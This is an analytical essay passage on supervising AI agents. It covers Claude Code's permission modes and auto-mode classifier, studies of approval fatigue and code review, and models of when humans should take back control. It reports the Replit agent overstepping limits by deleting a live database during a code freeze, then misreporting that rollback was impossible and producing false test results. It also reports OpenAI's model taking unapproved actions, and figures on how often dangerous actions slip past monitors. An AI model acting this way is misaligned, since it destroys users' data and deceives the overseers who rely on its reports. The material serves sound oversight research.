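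A doctor can lose a licence over a prescription as well as owe damages, but the agreement leaves a gap in professional discipline. In phases two and three, each renewal will carry the name of a prescriber who may not have looked at it before the pharmacy received it. The state has promised not to discipline prescribers merely because their names are on the renewals. It can cancel the whole agreement, which is a serious threat to the company but a drastic response to one bad renewal. An injured patient might therefore recover money from Doctronic while no clinician faces a professional penalty.

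Pavelle hopes to add injected drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the system has proved safe. Utah allowed an AI system to write new prescriptions within ten months of announcing that another could renew existing ones. The state's AI office has asked the licensing board to help evaluate about 40 proposals for new pilots. Margaret Busse, who heads the commerce department, told FOX 13 that the state does not yet know which clinical decisions AI should never make, though she always wants a person involved somewhere.

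None of these steps is unreasonable on its own, and staged authority is meant to permit a small extension after a good trial. A problem arises when the extension involves different risks from the trial. Nolla is looking into birth control, and Fadul told KSL that he hopes to treat patients from the age of 13. Results from 500 adults using acne cream would give the state little basis for deciding whether to allow either.

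## Coding agents: approving, interrupting and withdrawing permission

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes and runs code for a developer. To fix a broken payment page, for example, it searches the project's files, edits a few, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. A long task can take hundreds of actions, some of which could delete files or change a live service.

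Utah set out its prescription system's authority in a signed agreement and planned to widen it over three phases. A developer can widen a coding agent's authority mid-task with a keyboard shortcut, without having to supervise 250 cases first. Developers' habits therefore show how people supervise agents when they can set the level of supervision themselves, and whether those who approve an agent's actions check them.

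### What the agent can do without asking

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for permission before doing anything that could cause damage. According to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, Claude Code could read and analyse the files in its folder freely but needed a person's approval before it changed code or systems.

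In a typical prompt from Anthropic's documentation, the agent requests permission to run the project's tests, and the screen shows the exact command with a short description. The user can agree once, agree and stop further prompts for commands of that form, agree and switch to automatic mode, or refuse. Stopping further prompts saves a rule in the project's settings, so the permission still applies days later. Users and employers can also write rules that allow an action, require a prompt for it or forbid it. The software checks the prohibitions first, and a narrow permission can't override a broad ban.

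Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists several settings that change how much the agent does between questions.

| Mode | What the agent does without asking | What the user still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files | Approves most edits, commands and network access in advance |
| Accept edits | Also creates, changes and deletes files in the project folder | Reviews edits afterwards, approves most other commands in advance |
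| Plan | Explores the project and writes a plan | Approves the plan before any editing starts |
| Auto | Most actions, with a second model checking the riskier ones first | Steps in when the second model keeps blocking the agent |
| Bypass | Almost everything | Can interrupt, or review the result |

When prompts are turned off, a person no longer checks actions before the agent takes them. The agent's access still depends on the passwords it holds and on any sandbox, a closed-off environment that restricts its access to files and the network. An agent in bypass mode on an empty test machine may be safer than one in manual mode with access to customer records. Anthropic advises using bypass mode only where the agent can't cause damage.

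Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and newer versions start in it on every plan when a user is present. Sessions still start in manual mode at organisations that have applied the configuration for US health-privacy law. Scripted runs with no user present also start in manual mode, and the software refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged the approval beforehand.

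### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode became the default. The Claude Code data included complete sessions but covered only one product. The other source was Anthropic's API, through which other firms build agents on its models. It provided 998,481 individual actions from thousands of customers, which the researchers couldn't join into sessions. To protect privacy, the researchers had a Claude model classify the conversations rather than reading them themselves.

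New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, gave the agent full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of its turns, and experienced users in about 9%. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Half of all turns lasted under about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

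Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the two trends are averages over everyone with the same amount of experience, so they don't show whether users interrupted the sessions they had put on automatic approval. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who disliked the tool probably stopped using it long before their 750th session. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the rise in interruptions as small. Users let the other 91% of turns run, and the data don't show whether they were watching closely during those turns or doing something else.

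The reasons for interrupting are also weak evidence about safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) or to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In another 7% of cases, they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or releasing the code. Inside Anthropic, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Because interventions can fall while the work improves, the interruption rate alone is a poor measure of supervision.

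Interrupting works best when someone can undo the last action. The study classed 0.8% of the API actions in its sample, or about 8,000, as irreversible. An interruption would usually come too late for actions like these, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On complex tasks, it did this more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Most of these stops concerned what the user wanted. The agent offered a choice between approaches in 35% of them and sought approval or confirmation before acting in only 11%. Anthropic interprets this pattern as a sign that the model can gauge its own uncertainty to some extent, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. An agent also won't ask about a problem it hasn't detected, as with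 the one that misread the invoice.

Auto mode weakens this safeguard. Anthropic's documentation says the mode encourages the agent to keep working rather than ask clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. The February study's figures on how often the agent asks may not apply to people who now start in that mode.

Among API customers, too, people supervised simple work more closely than difficult work. The study found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Approving each step is harder when there are hundreds of steps. Anthropic therefore argues that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively, rather than require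 approval of every action. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its later research does support the doubts about step-by-step approval.

### Whether users read the prompts

Claude Code users approve almost all of its permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93%, and the company's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reported 97%. Most requests are harmless, so to test whether users were checking them, Anthropic had to show users some that should be refused.

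One coding study hired 1,053 paid professional testers without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, the approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though nothing dangerous could run. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since testers approved about five in six even early in a session.

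The testers may have been less careful than developers working on their own code, since they had no data to lose and may have assumed that nothing could go wrong in a test environment. But ordinary users of Claude Code don't seem to value the prompts much either. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and about half of active command-line users have written at least one rule that lets commands run without a prompt.

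The experiment provides a rare measured value for c, the share of errors that a reviewer catches. Suppose that answering a prompt takes ten seconds of a developer's time, worth $0.25, and that a dangerous command does $5,000 of damage. If the developer catches 70% of dangerous commands, the prompt pays for itself when at least one command in 14,000 is dangerous. At a catch rate of 13.6%, at least one in 2,720 must be dangerous, and at 5%, at least one in 1,000. The original rule treats each prompt as a separate decision, but if prompts wear people out, each extra one also lowers c for those that follow, so removing a thousand pointless prompts might improve safety more than adding a useful one.

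Users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. They may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design, so these rates don't measure how well people detect harm, but they do suggest that people read plans. A plan also comes at a natural break in the work and describes the result in words, whereas a request to approve a command interrupts the developer with a line of code and little context.

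### A model that approves in the user's place

In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, takes over most of the approving by sorting actions into acceptable and unacceptable. Harmless reading and ordinary edits inside the project generally skip it. It checks other actions, including most commands that could change something, in two stages. A fast first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass rechecks what was blocked.

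The classifier can block harmless actions or let dangerous ones through. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's own staff, the full system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, while the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5%. The share of dangerous actions that got through varied between tests.

| Test | Dangerous actions let through |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 17% |
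| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |

Attacks by Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, got through 12% of the time before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. The 17% rate comes from the most realistic cases but also the smallest sample. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. None of these rates is the chance that a session ends in harm, which also depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous.

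In a session with 500 checked actions, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% means about two needless blocks. These do little harm, because the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the software goes back to asking the user. This fixed trigger for escalation slows the agent down when the work has become unusual, without relying on the agent to notice.

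The classifier blocked 89% of the testers' dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the classifier had allowed. It follows that 137 commands were blocked by both and 110 were allowed by both. Having a person review the commands that the classifier allowed would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

That gain is smaller than one would expect from two independent checks. If the testers had been as good at spotting the classifier's 116 misses as they were at spotting dangerous commands in general, they would have caught about 16 of them instead of six. Some commands are probably hard for people and models alike, so a second check helps least where the first has failed. (The agent's own errors can cluster too, which complicates the mathematics of when a person should take back control.)

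Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because it covers only flagged sessions, a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

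The evidence supports using the classifier instead of a person who clicks through prompts, but not instead of a careful expert reviewing one important change. Anthropic itself described the early version as arguably a step backwards for anyone who approves every action carefully, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. To follow that advice, a firm has to decide in advance which changes are high-stakes and give the reviewer few enough of them to read properly.

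### An instruction and a hard limit: the Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database that only instructions protected. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using the agent to build an application. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reported that he had told it not to change any code without permission. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) quotes another instruction, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". He had also declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software.

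On the ninth day of the project, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the live company database, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. When he asked whether he could get the data back, the agent replied that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved version, would not work in this case. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces a later post in which Lemkin said the rollback had worked. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out that Replit's beginner's guide had already explained that a rollback also reverses database changes.

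Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) lists the changes he announced. Replit began separating development databases, where developers try things out, from production databases, which hold live data. It also improved its rollback system and developed a planning-only mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

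Lemkin's directions and the code freeze were instructions within the conversation the model used to choose its next action. They made deletion less likely but not impossible. Anthropic explains in its documentation that a user's instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the software allows. Separating the test and live databases creates a hard limit, provided the agent can't access the live one. The agent may still misread an instruction and issue a command to delete everything, but the command reaches only test data. Electronic exchanges and their regulators rely on the same principle when they enforce limits outside a trading program.

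Even a rule enforced outside the agent may not block everything it is meant to block. Anthropic warns that a rule forbidding a command blocks the form the agent usually writes, but that other forms of the same command may get past it. It recommends using a sandbox when the restriction has to hold. Withholding the password to a live database is more reliable than trying to forbid every command that could damage it.

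Better rollback reduces L, the loss if a deletion happens, but doesn't make a deletion less likely. It helps only if the supervisor knows rollback is available, and Lemkin at first relied on the agent's account. If he had believed it and started rebuilding by hand, the false reply could have done more harm than the deletion. A supervisor needs a way to check the system's state without going through the agent, such as a backup list or an independent log. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry records that the agent reportedly also produced false test results and invented data, so its reports were unreliable even before the deletion.

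### Reviewing twice as many changes

Most teams can catch an agent's mistakes later, when its work becomes a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, so dropping the approval prompts gives reviewers more to read.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times the earlier level. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

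AI may not account for all of the increase. When the researchers compared each developer with colleagues in the same month to remove trends affecting everyone, the increase associated with AI was 1.46 times. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use the tools. The company was also a favourable case because it had many new projects and no limit on spending on AI tools.

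Standard measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change (the revert rate) fell slightly. Review changed much more. The number of pull requests across the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

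These percentages give the following rough numbers for every 1,000 pull requests that the company handled before.

| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 390 | 650 |
| Approval without comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| None | 110 | 990 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3,100 |

The typical reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month, roughly as many as before. Most of the additional pull requests got either an approval without comment or no human review, and the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold.

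Steady revert rates are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, as He and colleagues conclude, but not evidence that reviewers still catch mistakes. The share of changes that go through with an error is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers miss. If 4% of changes contain an error and reviewers catch half of those, 2% go through with an error. The result is the same if the error rate falls to 2.5% and reviewers catch only a fifth. Better models or automated reviewers could have made up for weaker human review, and the company's figures can't separate these effects.

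The measures are also crude. Merge rate is a poor measure of quality once approval has become easier to get. A change gets reverted only if someone notices a fault and traces it to that change, and people who haven't read the code may be slower to do this. A security hole or a tangled design might go unreverted for years. At the same level of AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones made by AI. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

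A company could measure c by planting faults, as Anthropic did with its prompts. Or it could have people thoroughly review a random sample of changes, then compare later failures in that sample with later failures in the other changes.

Studies of public software projects give mixed evidence about how much attention AI-written work receives. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review, and that contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster than core members did. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, though those from four of the five agents drew more comments. The agents' pull requests may have merged faster because people gave them smaller and clearer tasks. At the company He and colleagues studied,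 AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more comments, which suggests that reviewers weren't ignoring the AI-written changes they looked at.

The decline in review may depend more on who submits the work than on whether AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among the very high-volume contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In projects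 active throughout the period, their rate fell only to about 40%. A few such contributors could therefore account for much of the unreviewed code.

### Withdrawing and restoring access at OpenAI

A supervisor can also withdraw an agent's authority after finding that the agent has exceeded it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods, after the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not predicted. Some of its actions looked acceptable individually but led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session for the user to inspect. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards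 caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

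## Mathematical models of when a human should take back control

OpenAI used its own judgement to decide when to suspend its long-running agent and when to let it resume. Researchers have tried to model such decisions mathematically. The simplest models treat each case separately, as the inequality for invoices does, while newer ones also account for what has recently gone wrong.

### Deferring case by case

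Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns which cases to decide itself and which to leave to an expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together. A classifier makes predictions, and a rejector chooses whether the classifier or the expert should decide each case. Deferring therefore means a takeover of one case rather than a review of it. The program should keep a case when

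expected loss if the program decides ≤ expected loss if the expert decides + the expert's fee.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the costs in this form for numerical predictions, with squared error as the loss. The rule allows for experts who make mistakes. Suppose a program gets 1% of domestic invoices and 10% of foreign ones wrong, a clerk gets 3% and 4% wrong, and the two kinds are equally common. The program alone has an error rate of 5.5% and the clerk alone 3.5%. If the program handles domestic invoices and the clerk handles foreign ones, the rate falls to 2.5%. Mozannar and Sontag's method also takes the expert into account when training the classifier. The classifier can get worse at foreign invoices, which the clerk handles, if that makes it better at domestic ones.

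An expert's time is more valuable when other cases are waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) derives a rule that defers a case to an expert when the expected loss from accepting the program's answer exceeds the loss from adding to the experts' queue. When the queue is full, the program's answer has to be used.

These rules work well for separate cases but less well for a chain of actions. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) criticises earlier methods for considering only the immediate outcome, when a treatment decision may affect the patient much later. Its method estimates how waiting one more step before deferring would change the long-term result. *ReDAct* (2026) applies deferral to language-model agents. Because errors compound over a long task, a small model passes individual actions to a larger one when it is uncertain.

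An agent's mistake can also make its next mistake more likely, as when the invoice agent works from a ledger that it has already corrupted. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments on this. In one, language models reused an early false claim as a premise and made further false claims. In the other, researchers inserted wrong steps into a model's earlier work, and its accuracy on later steps fell. The second effect appeared in models of all sizes but not in the versions that reason at length before answering. Since many current agents use reasoning models, it may be weaker in practice than in the experiment. The paper also cites a study in which false content faded as it passed from agent to agent, though some correct facts disappeared too.

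### Risk that jumps after an error

Yan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of incident. In a state incident, the agent forms, reports or passes on a false picture of the project or its surroundings. In an action incident, it proposes, attempts or reports an action that it cannot perform or that the rules do not allow. In one recorded coding session, an action incident occurred about five minutes in, when the agent tried to read a file at the wrong location although an earlier search had found the right one. A state incident followed three minutes later, when the agent reported that a setup step was missing from a file it had already inspected, although the file contained the step.

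To describe how incidents cluster, the researchers use a Hawkes process, a model that the statistician Alan Hawkes published in 1971 and that others have since applied to financial markets and cyberattacks. It gives the rate at which incidents are currently occurring. For state incidents, the rate at time t is

λₛ(t) = μₛ + Σ φₛₛ(t − u) + Σ φₛₐ(t − v).

The baseline μₛ is the rate when nothing has gone wrong recently. The first sum runs over the times u of earlier state incidents, and the second over the times v of earlier action incidents. The function φ gives the extra risk that an incident still adds after a given time, and it shrinks as that time grows. A similar equation gives the rate of action incidents. Incidents of one kind can therefore raise the risk of more of the same kind (self-excitation) or of the other kind (cross-excitation).

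In an invented example with only one kind of incident, an agent's baseline rate is 0.2 incidents an hour. Each incident raises the rate by 0.6 an hour, and this increase halves every 30 minutes.

| Time since the incident | Incidents per hour |
|---|---|
| Before it | 0.20 |
| Immediately after | 0.80 |
| 30 minutes | 0.50 |
| 1 hour | 0.35 |
| 2 hours | 0.24 |

The chance of an incident in the next hour is 18% in calm conditions and 41% immediately after an incident. If a second incident occurs 30 minutes after the first, the rate jumps from 0.5 to 1.1 incidents per hour, because the second incident's effect is added to what remains of the first's.

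Suppose each incident costs $100, and a supervisor who costs $40 an hour prevents 80% of them. Supervision is worth its cost when the expected rate without it is above 40 ÷ (0.8 × 100), or 0.5 incidents an hour. In this example, the rate stays above that threshold for 30 minutes after an incident, so the supervisor should take control when one occurs and hand it back 30 minutes later. But preventing an incident also prevents those it would have caused. Each incident directly causes 0.43 others on average, and these cause more, for a total of 0.76. Preventing one therefore saves about $176, which lowers the threshold to 0.28 incidents an hour and extends supervision to about 85 minutes. This estimate is rough because it assumes nobody would have supervised the later incidents, but it shows that supervisors can hand back control too early if they count only the direct cost of each error.

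### Whether past errors predict new ones

Yan and colleagues tested the idea on two archives of agents' work. One, AgentLogs, records coding agents working on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The researchers labelled incidents in 163 of its sessions, from five software projects. They fitted their model to the earlier tasks and tested it on 78 later sessions, which contained 52 incidents. They also fitted a comparison model that used the project, the type of AI model behind the agent and how long the session had run, but no information about earlier incidents.

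The second archive, ODCV-Bench, consists of 950 test runs in which agents pursue goals that conflict with their constraints. Of 9,017 decisions in these runs, 270 contained a failure such as a malformed command or a call to a nonexistent tool. The records lack exact times, so the researchers predicted whether each decision would contain a failure.

The predictions were scored by log likelihood, which raises a model's score for predicting incidents that happen and lowers it for predicting incidents that don't. Scores are in nats, which are based on the natural logarithm.

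| Prediction | Gain from knowing past incidents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs, timing | 10.0 nats | 3.0 to 17.6 |
| AgentLogs, timing and type | 15.3 nats | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| ODCV-Bench, per 1,000 decisions | 4.2 nats | 1.9 to 7.0 |

Using past incidents improved the predictions slightly in both archives. A gain of ten nats over 52 incidents is equivalent to raising the probability given to each incident by about 21%, after the penalty for false alarms. For ODCV-Bench, the equivalent increase is about 15% per failure.

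The AgentLogs result is fragile. Only eight of the 78 test sessions had more than one incident, and the gain was slightly negative in one of the five projects. In an earlier test on 26 sessions with 20 incidents, the gains were smaller and their 95% intervals included zero. The researchers then moved 52 sessions from the training set to the test set and refitted the model, which gave them more incidents to predict but no new data. They had already tried several versions of the model on the same sessions. They describe both analyses as exploratory.

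Errors can also cluster because some tasks are harder than others, even if no error causes another. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of error at each step, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Before the first step, the chance of an error is 5.5%. After an error at that step, the task is probably hard, and the chance of an error at the next step rises to 9.2%. In either case, an error is a warning, but the right response depends on the cause. If the error has corrupted the agent's information, a person can correct that information and hand the work back. If the task is too hard for the agent, correcting one error leaves the risk as high as before, and the person should probably finish the task.

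People may also respond too slowly. For AgentLogs, the researchers built the model's memory from components that fade over 0.8 to 3.2 minutes. After ten minutes, even the slowest component has lost over 95% of its strength. If a developer answered an alert ten minutes after an error, the model would by then predict little additional risk from that error.

### Choosing when to switch and how hard to check

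Yan and colleagues then ask how a supervisor should use this information. They model a project that is always in one of two regimes. In the first, a person directs the work with AI assistance and decides how much effort to spend on checking. In the second, the agent works alone with only a small automatic safeguard. The supervisor chooses when to move between the two, and tries to maximise the expected value of

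g(X(T)) + ∫ (f(X(t)) − C(t) − ½κν(t)²) dt − ½η[X] − χJ.

X is the project's quality, g is the project's value at the end, and f is the value of progress along the way. C is the running cost, which is higher when a person is in charge and rises with checking. [X] adds up the squared fluctuations in quality, so η sets how much the supervisor dislikes instability. J is the number of handovers, and χ is the penalty for each one. The supervisor chooses a switching rate ν rather than an exact moment to switch, and κ penalizes high rates. At a rate of ν, the average wait for a handover is 1/ν.

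In the simulated projects, checking reduces the risk from earlier incidents but does not change the baseline. If checking effort is e, on a scale from 0 to 1, the incident rate is the baseline plus (1 − e) times the contribution of past incidents. This assumption is based on experiments in which outside feedback, including from people, helped models repair code. Nobody has measured how much a supervisor's checking reduces later incidents in work like this.

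The learned policy, Hawkes-PPO, combines a record of recent incidents with PPO, a standard method for learning by trial and error from rewards. The record consists of 40 running totals, 20 for each kind of incident. Each incident adds one to the 20 totals for its kind, which then fade at different speeds. The researchers tested each policy on 4,096 simulated projects from each starting regime. Scores are in arbitrary units, and those closer to zero are better.

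| Policy | Agent starts | Person starts |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best policy with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Hawkes-PPO | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| PPO without the fading totals | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Agent works alone throughout | −98.1 | |
| Person in charge throughout | | −96.0 |

Hawkes-PPO closed 93% of the gap between leaving the agent alone and the full-information policy, and 75% of the gap between keeping a person in charge throughout and that same policy. In one simulated project, it moved towards takeover after incidents, then relaxed its checks and moved towards handing back control as time passed without more incidents. The memory of incidents did not help the two other standard learning methods the researchers tried, SAC and DDPG, so the benefit may depend on how they trained the policy.

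The share of time the person is in charge depends heavily on the costs and risks. With the agent starting, that share was 46% under the standard settings. It fell to 1% when past incidents had half their usual effect on risk, and rose to 74% when they had 1.5 times their usual effect. Raising the person's fixed cost by 25% cut the share from 46% to 14% and raised the average number of incidents from 5.4 to 6.2. A firm that slightly misjudges these quantities could end up with a very different policy, and the fragile AgentLogs result suggests that the effect of past incidents would be hard to estimate.

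All the tests of the policy used synthetic data. Yan and colleagues built the simulator so that errors led to more errors and checking weakened that effect, so the results show that a program can learn to exploit these effects where they exist. They also assume that the supervisor sees each incident promptly and knows its type. In the AgentLogs analysis, reviewers labelled incidents afterwards, sometimes using evidence that appeared later in the session. A supervisor watching live would have had a shorter and less reliable list. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delays could let incidents accumulate before a takeover and might favour constant supervision, but they leave that calculation for later work.

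The policy is also unsuitable for emergencies. Even at the highest switching rate the simulation allows, there is a 37% chance that a handover has still not happened after the average waiting time. Yan and colleagues say that critical incidents may need an immediate override. They also say that permissions and separate environments, like those Replit introduced after its agent deleted a database, should come first.

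### How corrections hide an agent's errors

A supervisor who relies on recent incidents needs a record of them, but people often correct an agent's mistakes without recording that it made any. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls the result masking. If an agent is right a share r of the time and a reviewer catches and corrects a share c of its errors, the share of finished work that is correct is

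q = r + (1 − r) × c.

An agent that is right 66.7% of the time, with a reviewer who catches 70% of its errors, delivers work that is 90% correct. Azevedo measures masking by q ÷ r, which is 1.35 here, so the agent looks 35% better than it is. (In his full example, the agent's true skill is 80%, and the 66.7% is a cautious estimate that discounts old evidence. Without the discount, the finished work would be 94% correct.)

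Masking also makes a decline hard to notice. If the agent's accuracy in this example falls by 16.7 points to 50%, the accuracy of the finished work falls by only five points, to 85%, because the reviewer corrects 70% of the additional errors. If Utah extended its prescription system's authority because of the good safety record so far, it would be removing the reviewers who helped produce that record.

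Azevedo recommends recording outcomes both before and after correction. This is good advice, but a log of corrections would not be enough to find r. In the example, the reviewer corrects 23.3% of the agent's work and misses another 10% that is wrong. From the log alone, the firm would estimate that the agent is right 76.7% of the time. To find the real figure, the firm would need to check a random sample more thoroughly or plant errors, as coding firms can do to test reviewers.

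The formula also gives the smallest share of work that someone must review. If reviewers check a random share s, the share of correct output is r + (1 − r) × c × s. For this to reach a target q,

s ≥ (q − r) ÷ ((1 − r) × c).

In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 55% of the time, the reviewer catches 65% of errors, and the target is 80% accuracy. Reaching the target means correcting errors in 25% of the work. Checking everything would correct 29.25%, so reviewers must check at least 85% of the work. Even if they check all of it, only 84% of the output will be correct, so a target of 90% would require a better agent or a better reviewer.

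This derivation depends on the work being selected for review at random. Reviewers need to see 85% of the errors, and if something could point them to the likely errors, they could check much less than 85% of the work.

Azevedo, an independent researcher, tested his theory on simulations built from the same assumptions and on one partly reconstructed software workflow with 2,400 items. At the review stage of that workflow, 62% of results were correct before correction and 90% after. In the simulations, a policy based only on corrected output gave agents 36% too much authority. Neither test shows how large masking is in a real firm. The arithmetic of masking needs few assumptions, but other parts of the theory depend on debatable choices. For example, few managers would want to follow his formula for allocating work. Unless a separate cap applies, it gives the most work to agents that are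 right about 75% of the time and less than a third as much to those that are right 99% of the time, because he defines the cost of oversight so that it rises sharply as an agent approaches perfection.

He also estimates how long an agent can work before someone needs to intervene. He takes the best quality the workflow can achieve, subtracts the required quality and a penalty for complexity, and divides the result by the rate at which quality declines. For the reconstructed workflow, this is (0.86 − 0.75 − 0.046) ÷ 0.012, or about 5.3 time periods. In simulations, the formula overestimated the time by about 20%. To use it, the firm also has to know how fast the agent is getting worse, which masking makes difficult.

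### Signals for a handover

Several kinds of signal could tell a supervisor which cases need attention.

| Signal | When it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence the agent states | Before an action | Errors the agent is sure about |
| Uncertainty score from a separate program | Before an action | Failures unlike those in its reference data |
| Recent incidents | After someone detects an error | The first error, and any that nobody detects |
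| Unfamiliar input | Before the agent starts on the case | Errors in ordinary-looking cases |

Stated confidence is the easiest of these to collect. An agent's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, the agent is right in 90% of the cases where it claims to be 90% sure. To be useful for choosing which cases to review, confidence must also be lower for the cases that turn out wrong. An agent that claims 90% confidence for every invoice and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but a clerk can't use its confidence to decide which invoices to check.

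Poor calibration is the easier problem to fix. The method in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* learns how often the model is right at each level of confidence and uses that figure in place of the model's confidence score. If invoices marked 95% are correct only 80% of the time, the firm can treat 95% as meaning 80%. But this correction can't separate right answers from wrong ones if both get the same confidence.

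Current evidence on agents is discouraging. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes stated confidence as unreliable during long tasks, citing earlier research rather than its own tests. It did test a related signal, the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of its own output. The signal was scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would score 0.5. Before the agents started work, the best probability-based signal scored 0.58 for one model and 0.67 for the other. While they were working, it scored 0.49 and 0.54. Both were fairly small open models, so the largest commercial ones may do better.

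LEASH, the system that Wang and colleagues built, uses a separate score. It handles tasks on a computer screen with a small, cheap agent that can pass control to a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Before using it, the researchers ran the small agent on sample tasks and saved its hidden states, the numbers inside the model as it processes a task. They labelled these states by whether the work succeeded or failed. In a new task, the score is

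squared distance from past successes − squared distance from past failures.

A high score means the agent's hidden state resembles those from its earlier failures. LEASH checks the score at the start and after each action, and hands the task to a human if the score passes a threshold. The researchers set the thresholds by how many tasks they wanted to escalate rather than by the probability of failure. This approach would suit a firm whose reviewers can handle only a fixed number of cases.

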